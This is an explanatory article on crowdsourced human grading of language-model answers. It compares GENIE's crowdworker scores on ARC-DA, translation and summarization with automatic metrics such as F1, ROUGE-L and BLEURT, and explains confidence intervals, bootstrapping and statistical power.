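# Crowdsourced Rubric Grading of Model Answers, with Confidence Intervals, Compared with Automatic Metrics

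## What crowdworkers are asked to judge, and what automatic metrics compute

Crowdsourced rubric grading is a way to score the free-form answers of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An evaluator sends the answers to many crowdworkers, people paid a small fee per task on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Each worker grades an answer against a written standard called a rubric. The evaluator converts the grades to numbers, averages them, and reports the average with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

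The alternative is an automatic metric, which is any score a computer calculates without a human grader. Older metrics count the words an answer shares with a known correct answer, while newer ones use another language model to grade the answer.

*A Leaderboard for Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Text Generation* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes GENIE, a public leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI. GENIE posted each system's answers to Mechanical Turk for crowdworkers to grade and also computed several automatic metrics for them. One of its tasks was ARC-DA, a set of school science questions. The systems tested on it are long out of date, but grading such answers is just as difficult today.

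### Why the answer key is never complete

ARC-DA began as a multiple-choice test. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, took 7,787 exam questions, removed the answer options and kept the questions that still made sense without them. The original test could easily be marked by checking which letter a system picked, but in ARC-DA somebody has to decide whether a written answer is right.

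One of the questions is "Water freezing is an example of what?" Its key lists five gold answers, which are reference answers accepted as correct. One describes the process, "liquid changing to a solid", and the other four name the general kind of event, such as "phase transition" and "state change". The researchers built these keys by having five crowdworkers answer every question. In-house reviewers then removed wrong answers, added correct ones the workers had missed, and put a short version beside any wordy one ("gas" beside "an invisible gas in the air"). They also removed questions that were too open, such as "Name an insect." This left 2,985 questions with 8,436 gold answers, fewer than three per question on average. Most of the answers are only two or three words long.

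Even an answer key made with this much care can omit good answers. The instruction sheet for the crowdworkers who wrote the answers used the freezing question as an example and suggested "a phase change" and "something solidifying" as good answers, but neither is among the five in the key. Other questions have only one right idea but many ways of putting it. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues give the example of "gravity", which a system might also call "the force of gravity", "gravitational force" or "gravitation".

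### The five-level rating scale

The main reason for paying people to grade is that a person who knows some science can accept "something solidifying" without finding it on a list. In GENIE, crowdworkers were given instructions and examples, then read a question and a system's answer and rated how satisfactory the answer was on a five-level agreement scale. GENIE converted the levels to evenly spaced scores: 1.00 for "strongly agree", 0.75 for "agree", 0.50 for "neutral", 0.25 for "disagree" and 0.00 for "strongly disagree".

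A system's human score is the mean of these ratings, usually shown as a percentage. If four answers get "strongly agree", "agree", "agree" and "disagree", the score is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4, or about 69%.

The numbers are a convention that treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but workers may not use the scale so evenly. Quite different sets of ratings can also have the same mean. A human score of 75% could come from workers who mildly agreed with every answer, or from a system with three perfect answers for every worthless one, so it does not show that three in four answers were right.

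The wording of the scale matters too. *KPQA* (2020), which introduced a metric for generated answers, also used five levels on Mechanical Turk, but its scale ran from "completely wrong" to "completely correct". Workers have more reason to mark down a clumsy but true answer when they rate satisfaction than when they rate correctness.

### Itemised rubrics

The word "rubric" has since changed meaning, and in research from 2025 and 2026 it usually refers to an itemised rubric, a list of separate criteria for one question, each of which the answer either meets or fails. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for separate qualities, as GENIE did for news summaries, where workers judged conciseness apart from overall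 quality. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions; the paper's examples include HealthBench, a 2025 test of answers to medical questions. ARC-DA's scale is holistic under this scheme, and Chen and colleagues regard holistic rubrics as a forerunner of the structured kind.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) sets out the usual way to turn a list of criteria into a score. Criterion *i* carries p<sub>i</sub> points, and z<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

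$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

The denominator includes only the positive points, so a criterion that describes an error can have negative points and lower the score. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, does not weight its criteria. It divides the number of "yes" verdicts across the whole test by the total number of criteria, so a question with ten criteria counts twice as much as one with five.

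Suppose a teacher wrote two criteria for the freezing question: the answer names a change of state, and it gets the direction right. "Solid changing to a liquid" meets the first and fails the second. If the criteria are worth equal points, the answer scores 0.5. If the direction is worth three points and the change of state one, it scores 0.25. The grader's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from whoever set the points.

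Much therefore depends on how the list is written. The rules in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) are typical: each criterion covers one aspect, criteria joined by "and" are split into separate items, and no two criteria penalise the same error. The evaluator gets a record of which requirements an answer failed, which a single rating can't provide. But as *ExecRubrics* points out, the formula assumes that criteria add up independently. This is doubtful when one error makes the rest of an answer useless. *Autorubric* (2026) recommends yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and graded scales where differences of degree are meaningful. A page of medical advice offers much more to itemise than a two-word ARC-DA answer.

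### What the automatic metrics compute

The simplest word-overlap metric in ARC-DA is F1, which follows the conventions that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, set for a reading-comprehension test. The program first strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from the system's answer and from the gold answer. It then treats each as an unordered bag of words and counts the words they share. Precision *P* is the shared fraction of the system's answer, recall *R* is the shared fraction of the gold answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

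$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in gold}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. When a question has several gold answers, the program keeps the score for the best match, and the system's score is the average over all questions. The metric is old but still used. *BOS Summary* (2026) uses the same calculation for QuAC, a test of question answering in dialogue.

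Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD by taking one person's answer to each question and scoring it against the other people's answers, as they would a system's. The human answers got an F1 score of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD answers are phrases copied from a passage the reader is given, so their wording varies much less than that of ARC-DA answers.

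ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed it for summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For a gold answer of *m* words and a system's answer of *n* words,

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{R+\beta^2P}$$

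The weight β sets how much recall matters relative to precision. ARC-DA sets β = 1, which weights them equally and again gives a harmonic mean. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" keeps three of the four words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" keeps two and scores 0.5. As with F1, ARC-DA scores an answer against its best-matching gold answer. When both are computed on the same words, ROUGE-L cannot exceed F1, because every word in the common subsequence is also a shared word. Published ROUGE-L figures can still be higher than F1, because ARC-DA's version reduces words to their stems and so matches "change" with "changing".

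GENIE reported other metrics besides:

- BLEU, from machine translation, is the percentage of the system's words and short word sequences that also occur in the references, with a penalty for output that is too short.
- BERTScore compares words by their vectors, the numerical representations that a neural network called BERT assigns to them in context. Two different words with similar meanings can then earn partial credit.
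- BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further on human ratings, so that its output predicts the rating a person would give. The scale has no natural zero, and some systems on GENIE had negative scores.

A model judge is a language model instructed in writing to grade another model's answer. It can use either sort of rubric. Under the prompt in *CoCA* (2026), the judge marks each criterion on a list as present or not present, and a criterion with several parts counts as present only if the answer satisfies all of them. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* (2026) also lists criteria, but the judge gives a single overall rating from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). GENIE workers did a similar task, but how closely the judge's ratings agree with human ones has to be measured.

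### Two answers, marked three ways

In an example from Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues, the gold answer is "from liquid to solid" and the system's answer is "from solid to liquid". All four words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.0, even though the answer has the process backwards. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers has length two ("from … to", for instance), so ROUGE-L is 2/4 = 0.5. A careful grader would choose "strongly disagree", or 0.00.

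ARC-DA contains a nearly identical case. In the multiple-choice version of the freezing question, one wrong option was "solid changing to a liquid". A system that gave this as its direct answer would get an F1 of 1.0 against the gold answer "liquid changing to a solid".

In the second case the gold answer is "gravity" and the system's answer is "the force of gravity". After the program removes "the", three words remain, and one of them matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. ROUGE-L is also 0.5, or 0.4 if the program leaves the article in. The grader would choose "strongly agree", which scores 1.00.

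| System's answer | Gold answer | F1 | ROUGE-L | Careful grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from solid to liquid | from liquid to solid | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| the force of gravity | gravity | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.4 with "the") | 1.00 |
| gravitation | gravity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The wrong answer gets a higher F1 score than both right answers. ROUGE-L does a little better, but with the article removed, it gives the same score to the wrong answer in the first row and the right answer in the second.

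Adding "the force of gravity" and "gravitation" to the key would give both answers full marks, though a system could still word the answer in a way the key lacks. No addition to the key would lower the F1 of "from solid to liquid", because F1 ignores word order. Grading more answers would fix neither error, because both are forms of bias, which is error in a score that does not shrink as the sample grows. Missing phrasings lower the score and ignoring word order raises it, and the two errors would cancel only by luck.

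Human graders are also imperfect, because they misread, hurry and disagree with one another. Whether to use their score or an automatic one depends first on accuracy, then on cost and turnaround. An accurate score is close to the mark a professional examiner would give and ranks two systems in the right order. An evaluator pays crowdworkers again for every new system, whereas F1 is practically free once the answer key exists, and a model judge costs something in between. When Lin proposed ROUGE, he noted that even simple manual grading for one large summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. F1 takes seconds to compute, while GENIE sent answers to its workers on a fixed schedule. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues still preferred GENIE's human score for ARC-DA, "despite the turnaround time".

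## A working system: GENIE and its grades for science answers

GENIE went online in January 2021. Until then, researchers who wanted people to grade a system's text mostly recruited their own workers and wrote their own instructions. VentureBeat's *Allen Institute launches GENIE, a leaderboard for human-in-the-loop language model benchmarking* quoted Daniel Khashabi, one of the lead developers, as saying that these case-by-case methods were hard to compare. GENIE offered everyone the same instructions, scale and pool of workers. Besides the science questions of ARC-DA, it covered German-to-English translation, short summaries of news articles, and a commonsense task in which a system explains a pair of observations.

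### From upload to score

A developer first ran a system on the test set, the questions held back for final scoring, and uploaded a file that paired each question's identifier with the system's answer. Because GENIE never ran the system itself, it relied on developers to follow the rules. For translation, for example, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) prohibited entrants from using the reference translations of the test sentences.

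GENIE then computed the automatic metrics for the uploaded answers and created tasks for crowdworkers only if that step succeeded. The workers graded only part of each test set, covering answers to 800 of the 1,397 ARC-DA questions and 300 news summaries, which take longer to read.

The first version of GENIE drew a new random sample for every submission. Two samples of 800 from ARC-DA would share about 458 questions on average, so one system could get a slightly easier set than another. By 2022, Khashabi and colleagues had switched to a single random sample for all submissions. An easy or hard sample then affects every system alike, though it can still make all the scores a little too high or too low.

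GENIE posted the tasks on Mechanical Turk on weekdays at 10am Pacific time, because the people working on a Sunday night may differ from those working on a Tuesday morning. To take a task, a worker needed:

- at least 5,000 completed tasks on the platform;
- an approval rate of at least 99% from the people who had paid for those tasks;
- a location in a country where most people are native English speakers, such as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia;
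- a pass in a qualification test made from the task's training questions.

These requirements select for experienced and careful workers, but not for knowledge of science. The approval rate covers work of every kind, and the qualification test was meant to check that workers had read the instructions and could handle the task. GENIE later began checking workers during the job by replacing 5% of the answers with known good ones and another 5% with known bad ones. A statistical model used the results to identify careless workers, and GENIE discarded their ratings and barred them from later tasks.

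The program converted the remaining ratings to numbers, averaged them, and calculated a 95% confidence interval by resampling the observed ratings with replacement (bootstrapping). The leaderboard showed the human score and its interval beside the automatic metrics. GENIE also kept a history of the ratings for each answer and each worker so that researchers could study the grading later.

Khashabi and colleagues limited how many submissions GENIE would grade in a given period and asked developers to send few. They did this partly because grading cost money, but also because a developer who enters twenty versions of a system and keeps the best score has partly selected for luck.

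### Absolute scores and rolling entry

GENIE scores how well each system does its task instead of asking workers which of two systems gave the better answer, because a ranking can't show whether the best system is any good. Absolute scores also let developers compare a new system with an older one without paying workers to grade the older one again.

Like the annual WMT translation contest, GENIE collected absolute human ratings, but it accepted entries all year. It also kept its questions fixed. Dynabench, another human-in-the-loop leaderboard, kept changing its questions to make them harder for current systems, which makes scores from different months difficult to compare.

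All of this relies on workers in October grading the same way as workers in March. Khashabi and colleagues required an evaluation to give similar results when repeated a week later, and tested this by running one evaluation on three different weekdays. The scores were stable, but three weekdays are a short trial for a leaderboard meant to track progress over years. A confidence interval does not account for gradual changes in who the workers are or what they expect of a machine.

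Another principle was that every score should come with a measure of its uncertainty. Many leaderboards with automatic metrics print only a number to one decimal place, so readers may treat 61.4 as better than 61.2. With a margin of error, as in 75 ± 2, readers can more easily see that such a small difference may not be meaningful.

### ARC-DA's results

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues reported human scores for five systems on ARC-DA. All five started from T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and trained on ARC-DA's 1,250 training questions. Four used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 already trained on several other question-answering datasets. Two of those four also received ten sentences that a search engine retrieved from a large collection of science text, using the question as the query. Two had extra training on the original multiple-choice questions.

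| System | Human score (GENIE) | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 66 ± 3 | not given | 50.0 |
| UnifiedQA | 72 (+2, −3) | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| UnifiedQA, retrieval | 75 ± 2 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| UnifiedQA, multiple-choice training | 75 ± 2 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| UnifiedQA, both | 81 ± 2 | 61.4 | 63.2 |

The human scores are 15 to 20 points higher than F1. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues took this to mean that the answer key lacks many good answers and phrasings, which is very likely true. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how many are missing. A worker gives an answer half marks by choosing "neutral", whereas F1 gives half marks for sharing half the words, and there is no reason for the two to be equivalent.

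Workers gave both of the middle two systems 75, but the one with retrieval scored 4.2 points higher on F1. Retrieval may have helped that system use the same words as the answer key without making its answers better. The human scores can't establish this, because each has an interval of two points on either side, and the true difference could easily be two or three points in either direction. The scores also date from early 2021, when GENIE still drew a new sample for each submission, so the workers probably graded the two systems on partly different questions.

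Apart from that tie, F1 and ROUGE-L ranked the systems in the same order as the crowdworkers did. But ARC-DA may be an unusually easy test for word-overlap metrics. The researchers who built it first dropped about half of the original questions for containing phrases such as "which of", since these questions rarely make sense without the answer options. They then kept a question only if at least two crowdworkers had answered it and at least two of the answers shared a meaningful word. As a result, people tend to answer the remaining questions in similar words. Counting shared words should work less well on questions with more varied answers.

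### One expert's marks

To compare the crowdworkers' scores with an examiner's, one author of the ARC-DA paper graded four of the systems by hand, giving partial credit for imperfect answers. This expert graded answers to the development set, 338 questions that developers use to check a system while building it, whereas the crowdworkers had graded answers to the test set.

| System | Expert score | F1 | ROUGE-L | Expert score minus GENIE's |
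|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 78.8 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 7 |
| UnifiedQA, retrieval | 84.0 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 9 |
| UnifiedQA, multiple-choice training | 78.7 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 4 |
| UnifiedQA, both | 85.9 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 5 |

The expert scored every system four to nine points higher than the crowdworkers did. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues treated the expert score as the true one and concluded that GENIE's scores were slightly too low. They suggested that workers sometimes made mistakes and that some unreliable workers got past the quality controls. Such errors lower a good system's score, because a mistaken rating of a perfect answer can only be too low. From preliminary tests, they estimated that a perfect set of answers might score only about 90% on GENIE.

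A ceiling of 90% could account for most of the gap. Suppose that workers give perfect answers 0.90 on average and, by similar slips, give worthless answers 0.10. A system with an expert score of 85.9% would then have a human score of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.859, or about 79%. The systems at 84.0, 78.8 and 78.7 would have about 77%, 73% and 73%. Their scores on GENIE were 81, 75, 72 and 75, all within about two points of these predictions. The 0.10 is a guess, but if it is roughly right, careless grading also shrinks the differences between systems, so a ten-point gap in the expert's marks becomes an eight-point gap in the crowd's.

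The two sets of questions also differ, and Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues noted that systems usually do slightly worse on a test set. The automatic metrics give a rough check on this. F1 was 3.4 and 2.3 points higher on the development set than on the test set for the two systems with retrieval, but nearly the same on both sets for the two without. The development questions therefore seem to have suited retrieval, which may partly explain the nine-point gap in the second row.

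The ceiling also depends on when the answers were graded. The first description of GENIE, from the same period as these scores, did not include the hidden test questions or the statistical filter for careless workers. If those additions worked, a perfect set of answers would have scored higher by 2022. Khashabi and colleagues' later paper still printed the 2021 results for UnifiedQA, so the ARC-DA leaderboard listed any later entries alongside scores from the older procedure.

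The crowdworkers' scores tied the two systems at 75, but on the development set the expert put the system with retrieval 5.3 points ahead of the one with multiple-choice training. F1 had also favoured the system with retrieval on both sets. It is quite possible that F1 was right about this pair and that the crowdworkers' scores were too noisy to show the difference. This isn't certain, though, because with only 338 questions, chance could shift each expert score by about four points.

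Before its training on ARC-DA, UnifiedQA correctly answered 86.8% of the multiple-choice versions of the same 1,397 test questions without retrieval and 92.6% with it. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues called the direct-answer scores "roughly comparable" and inferred that removing the options had not necessarily made the questions harder. A system without options can't guess among four letters, but it can give any correct answer and doesn't face the fine distinctions that exam writers build into wrong options. The expert scores are close enough to the multiple-choice results to make this inference believable, while GENIE's scores, taken at face value, would have suggested a larger drop.

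### Translations and summaries

The clearest failure of a word-overlap metric on GENIE is in translation. Khashabi and colleagues used GENIE to evaluate the German-to-English systems entered in the 2021 WMT contest, a human translation, and four models of their own of decreasing size. The numbers in those four models' names are the counts of processing layers in the half that takes in German and the half that produces English.

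| Translation | Human score | ROUGE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermelon (contest entry) | 75.7 ± 2.0 | 64.8 | 34.7 |
| VolcTrans-AT (contest entry) | 75.2 ± 2.0 | 64.8 | 34.6 |
| Human translation | 75.2 ± 2.0 | 59.3 | 30.0 |
| GENIE-large-6-6 | 70.4 (+1.9, −2.0) | 63.3 | 31.3 |
| GENIE-base-6-6 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| GENIE-base-3-3 | 65.3 ± 2.3 | 62.7 | 23.9 |
| GENIE-base-1-1 | 50.7 (+2.3, −2.4) | 59.3 | −0.2 |

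The human translation and the weakest model have the same ROUGE score, 59.3, but crowdworkers rated them 24.5 points apart, a gap too wide for sampling error to plausibly explain. The workers had no more information than ROUGE uses, since both compare each translation with an English reference. But ROUGE gives a good translation a lower score when its wording differs from the reference. BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, mostly avoids this problem and scores the human translation 30 points above the weakest model. However, it still ranks the human translation below GENIE-large-6-6, which crowdworkers rated almost five points lower than the human translation.

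ROUGE does much better when the systems resemble one another. The crowdworkers' scores rank the four GENIE models by size, and so does ROUGE, except for a tie at the top. Khashabi and colleagues cited the crowdworkers' ordering as evidence that their human scores were valid. It is fair evidence, though a mild test, since ROUGE produces nearly the same ordering. But ROUGE cannot be used here to compare a human translator with a machine that has learned to imitate the style of the references.

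The human translation scored 75.2, so 100% isn't a realistic target. The two best machine systems matched that score. Either they had reached this translator's standard, or crowdworkers who had a reference translation could not tell the difference.

In the summarization task, each worker saw a system's summary next to the gold one, unlabeled and in random order, so a score near 50 can't be compared with a 50 on ARC-DA.

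| System | Human score | ROUGE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous entry | 50.6 ± 3 | 35.8 | −21.7 |
| Pegasus | 48.7 (+3.1, −3.4) | 39.1 | −17.0 |
| T5 | 47.5 ± 3.3 | 37.9 | −14.3 |

The crowdworkers scored the anonymous entry highest, while Pegasus came first on ROUGE and T5 came first on BLEURT. The three confidence intervals for the human scores overlap by about half their width, so 300 graded summaries were too few to establish an order among the systems or to show which metric was right.

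On the commonsense task, by contrast, every method ranked T5 above GPT-2, an older model with no training for the task. The human scores were 75.9 for T5 and 45.1 for GPT-2, and the ROUGE scores were 44.6 and 19.7. Almost any metric can detect the difference when one system is far better than another of the same general kind.

### How much a one-point difference means

Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues advised readers to treat F1 and ROUGE-L as useful proxies but to draw no conclusions from small differences, such as 1%. The advice is sound, but GENIE's results suggest that one point is too low a threshold. On the development set, extra multiple-choice training raised UnifiedQA's ROUGE-L by 4.1 points, well above that threshold, while the expert score changed by only 0.1.

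Models with similar metric scores can also differ greatly in quality. GENIE-large-6-6 is only 0.6 points above GENIE-base-3-3 on ROUGE, but crowdworkers put it 5.1 points ahead, well outside the margin of error. BERTScore compresses differences even more. On ARC-DA, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters had a human score of 60.9 and the full-sized model had 66.0, but their BERTScores were 91.9 and 92.4. A threshold low enough to detect that half-point improvement in BERTScore would be too low for ROUGE-L, where a four-point difference came with no real improvement.

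Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues report a ROUGE score of 50.0 for T5 on ARC-DA, while Khashabi and colleagues report 47.4, though both papers give it a human score of 66. For the UnifiedQA systems in both papers, the ROUGE scores differ by only 0.1. The T5 answers may have come from separate training runs, or the ROUGE settings may have differed. Either way, comparing ROUGE scores across the two papers could show a difference of 2.6 points that had nothing to do with the systems.

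The leaderboard has too few systems to provide a better rule. The ARC-DA results come from half a dozen models related to T5, most of which Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues built, and Khashabi co-wrote both papers. A metric that ranks these models correctly might fail on models that answer in a different style. Khashabi and colleagues rightly declined to study how closely the metrics correlate with human scores until GENIE had graded more models.

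GENIE's workers chose their own tasks and were not randomly assigned to systems, so part of any difference between two systems' scores may come from differences between the people who graded them. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledged that the workers who chose these tasks may not be typical, and that this is hard to correct for. The live system also used one procedure at a time for everybody, so its results can't show whether the 99% approval rule or the 10am posting made the scores more reliable. The evidence for how accurate the scores were on ARC-DA is the judgment of one expert, who belonged to the team that built the dataset and used different questions.

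### What became of GENIE

By 2022, according to Khashabi and colleagues, GENIE had received about 50 submissions from ten groups. That is a modest total for several leaderboards, since the original multiple-choice ARC, which a computer can grade for free, had 35 entries on a single leaderboard by January 2021. Outsiders would also not have found it easy to run the same grading themselves. The public collection of GENIE's grading forms, *evaluation interfaces*, is by its own description a work in progress, with instructions that work only for summaries.

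In 2025, Ai2 announced that it would archive its general leaderboard site at the end of April, and later moved the date to mid-May. Past results were to stay visible, but the site would take no new submissions, and it had already stopped creating accounts. Ai2 did not mention GENIE in the later notice, and GENIE had its own website. But GENIE was built on the general site's software and collected its entries through it, so the archiving very probably ended new submissions to GENIE, if it was still taking any.

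Unlike GENIE, Ai2's next public project with human graders, *SciArena* (2025), let researchers ask their own questions about the scientific literature. It showed them answers from two models side by side, with the models' names hidden. The researcher voted for the better answer, declared a tie, or rejected both. An Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turned the votes into a ranking. The first votes, more than 13,000, came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. After the public launch, 1,693 users cast another 3,919 votes.

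SciArena gave up the fixed set of questions and the absolute score that GENIE's developers had insisted on, and in return got graders who knew the subject and cared about the answer. Their criteria are less clear. Of the 985 written explanations that voters left, 23.4% mentioned the quality of citations and 19.1% completeness, while only 5.0% mentioned factual accuracy. Some of the comments about citations concerned whether the cited papers existed, so accuracy mattered more than the 5.0% suggests. Even so, a vote for the more thorough answer doesn't show that the answer is correct.

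Ai2 retired SciArena on July 15, 2026, and does not appear to have replaced it. The nine newest posts on Ai2's *Latest research* page, dated October 7 to November 3, 2026, include several new benchmarks but no crowd-graded leaderboard. One post describes a test in which language models judged whether research ideas were new, and small changes to the setup could produce very different verdicts.

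## The statistics of a human score: standard errors, intervals and what they leave out

The best ARC-DA system in GENIE, UnifiedQA with retrieval and multiple-choice training, received a human score of 80.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.6 to 82.9. The interval estimates how far the score might move if GENIE repeated the grading with a new sample of questions and workers. A short formula gives almost the same interval, but it assumes that the ratings are independent, and crowdsourced ratings often aren't.

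### From ratings to a standard error

Suppose an evaluator collects *n* ratings, each a number from 0 to 1, and single ratings have a standard deviation of σ. If the ratings are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of the ratings has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

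With hundreds of ratings, the mean is close to normally distributed, by the central limit theorem. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the mean ± 1.96σ/√n. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many ratings because of the square root.

The evaluator doesn't know σ in advance but can put a ceiling on it. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average squared rating cannot exceed the average rating μ. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which makes it at most μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Therefore

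$$\text{SE} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

Khashabi and colleagues derive the same bound from a more general result, the Bhatia–Davis inequality. The bound is largest when μ is 0.5, where σ can reach 0.5. The maximum standard error is then 0.5/√800, or 1.77 points, for 800 answers and 0.5/√300, or 2.89 points, for 300. Khashabi and colleagues quote the same limits for GENIE's two sample sizes. The widest possible 95% intervals are therefore about ±3.5 and ±5.7 points.

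The real intervals are narrower than the maximum possible width. The one around 80.8 extends an average of 2.15 points on each side, which implies a standard error of 2.15/1.96, or 1.10 points (0.0110 on the 0-to-1 rating scale). If workers rated 800 answers, the standard deviation of the ratings, σ, was 0.0110 × √800, or about 0.31. The largest possible σ for a mean of 80.8 is 0.39, which would give an interval of ±2.7 points, but this would require workers to give 1.00 to about 81 of every 100 answers and 0.00 to the rest. A σ of 0.31 fits ratings that are closer together, such as 62 of "strongly agree", 19 of "agree", 5 of "neutral" and 7 each of "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

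The value of σ also depends on the system. The same calculation gives about 0.37 for the T5 model that scored 66.0 and 0.43 for the smaller T5 that scored 60.9. Weaker systems mix good answers with bad ones, so their scores are less certain for the same number of ratings.

### The bootstrap

GENIE computes its intervals by bootstrapping, a common practice in machine translation. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, set out the method for BLEU, which needs it because a BLEU score is not an average of scores for single sentences and the formula above doesn't apply. For human ratings, the steps are:

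1. Take the *n* observed ratings.
2. Draw *n* ratings from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some ratings will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Average the ratings drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Sort the 1,000 averages and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25.
6. Report the lowest and highest of the remaining 950 as the ends of the 95% interval.

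The method assumes that resampling from one sample closely approximates drawing new samples from the population. Koehn tested this by dividing 30,000 translated sentences into 100 test sets of 300. He computed a 95% interval from each test set alone and checked whether it contained the BLEU score for all 30,000 sentences. 97 of the 100 intervals did, which is consistent with 95% coverage for a trial of that size.

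For a plain average such as a human score, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as the formula, since the standard deviation of the resampled averages is almost exactly σ/√n. Like the formula, it assumes the ratings are independent, because step 2 draws them individually. The difference between +2.1 and −2.2 in GENIE's interval has no meaning, because with 1,000 resamples chance moves each end by about 0.1 points.

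### Comparing two systems

UnifiedQA with retrieval but no multiple-choice training scored 75.3 (+2.3, −2.4), which is 5.5 points lower. Its standard error is about 1.20 points. For two independent samples, the variances add, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{1.10^2 + 1.20^2} \approx 1.63$$

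The difference is therefore 5.5 ± 3.2 points. Multiple-choice training very probably helped, but the benefit could be as small as two points or as large as nine.

Checking whether two intervals overlap, as many readers do, is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. Two intervals of ±2.2 stop overlapping only when the scores are 4.4 points apart, but a gap of 3.1 points is enough to rule out a true difference of zero.

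Grading both systems on the same questions usually narrows the interval for the difference. Some questions are hard for every system, and an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores together, so much of the bad luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two systems' ratings on the same question, then

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

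With *r* = 0.5, the difference would be 5.5 ± 2.3, but if *r* were 0, pairing would not narrow the interval. GENIE's first random samples of ARC-DA questions overlapped by more than half, so ±3.2 is probably a little too wide even for the 2021 scores. The single sample that GENIE adopted later allows full pairing, but calculating the paired interval requires the ratings for each question, not just the two separate intervals on the leaderboard.

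Koehn's bootstrap for comparing two systems accounts for pairing because it resamples the sentences and scores both systems on each resample. If one system scores higher in at least 95% of resamples, the evaluator concludes that it is better.

A leaderboard lets readers make many comparisons at once. GENIE graded the 24 systems in the 2021 translation contest, which form 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally good, about 14 pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using Šidák's procedure to widen the intervals so that, 95% of the time, all of them contain the true differences. For 276 pairs, each interval would extend 3.74 standard errors instead of 1.96. Two translation systems with intervals of ±2.0 would then have to be 5.4 points apart, not 2.8, before a reader could call one better.

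### How many answers a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To reach it, the true difference δ must exceed the threshold of 1.96 standard errors by another 0.84, because a normal variable lands above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre 80% of the time. With independent samples of *n* answers per system, this gives

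$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ = 0.31, the requirements are:

| True difference | Answers to grade per system |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 600 |
| 2 points | 3,800 |
| 1 point | 15,000 |

GENIE's 800 answers are enough to detect a difference of about 4.3 points. Pairing with *r* = 0.5 would halve every number in the table, but detecting a one-point difference would still require 7,500 answers per system, and ARC-DA has only 1,397 test questions. For news summaries, GENIE grades 300 per system, so it would detect a true difference of three points only about one time in four.

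Koehn's experiment illustrates statistical power. On all 30,000 sentences, a Spanish-to-English system scored 28.9 BLEU and a Danish-to-English system scored 26.9. The paired bootstrap showed the Spanish system to be better in 65 of the 100 small test sets, so an evaluator using only one of these sets would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing a real difference.

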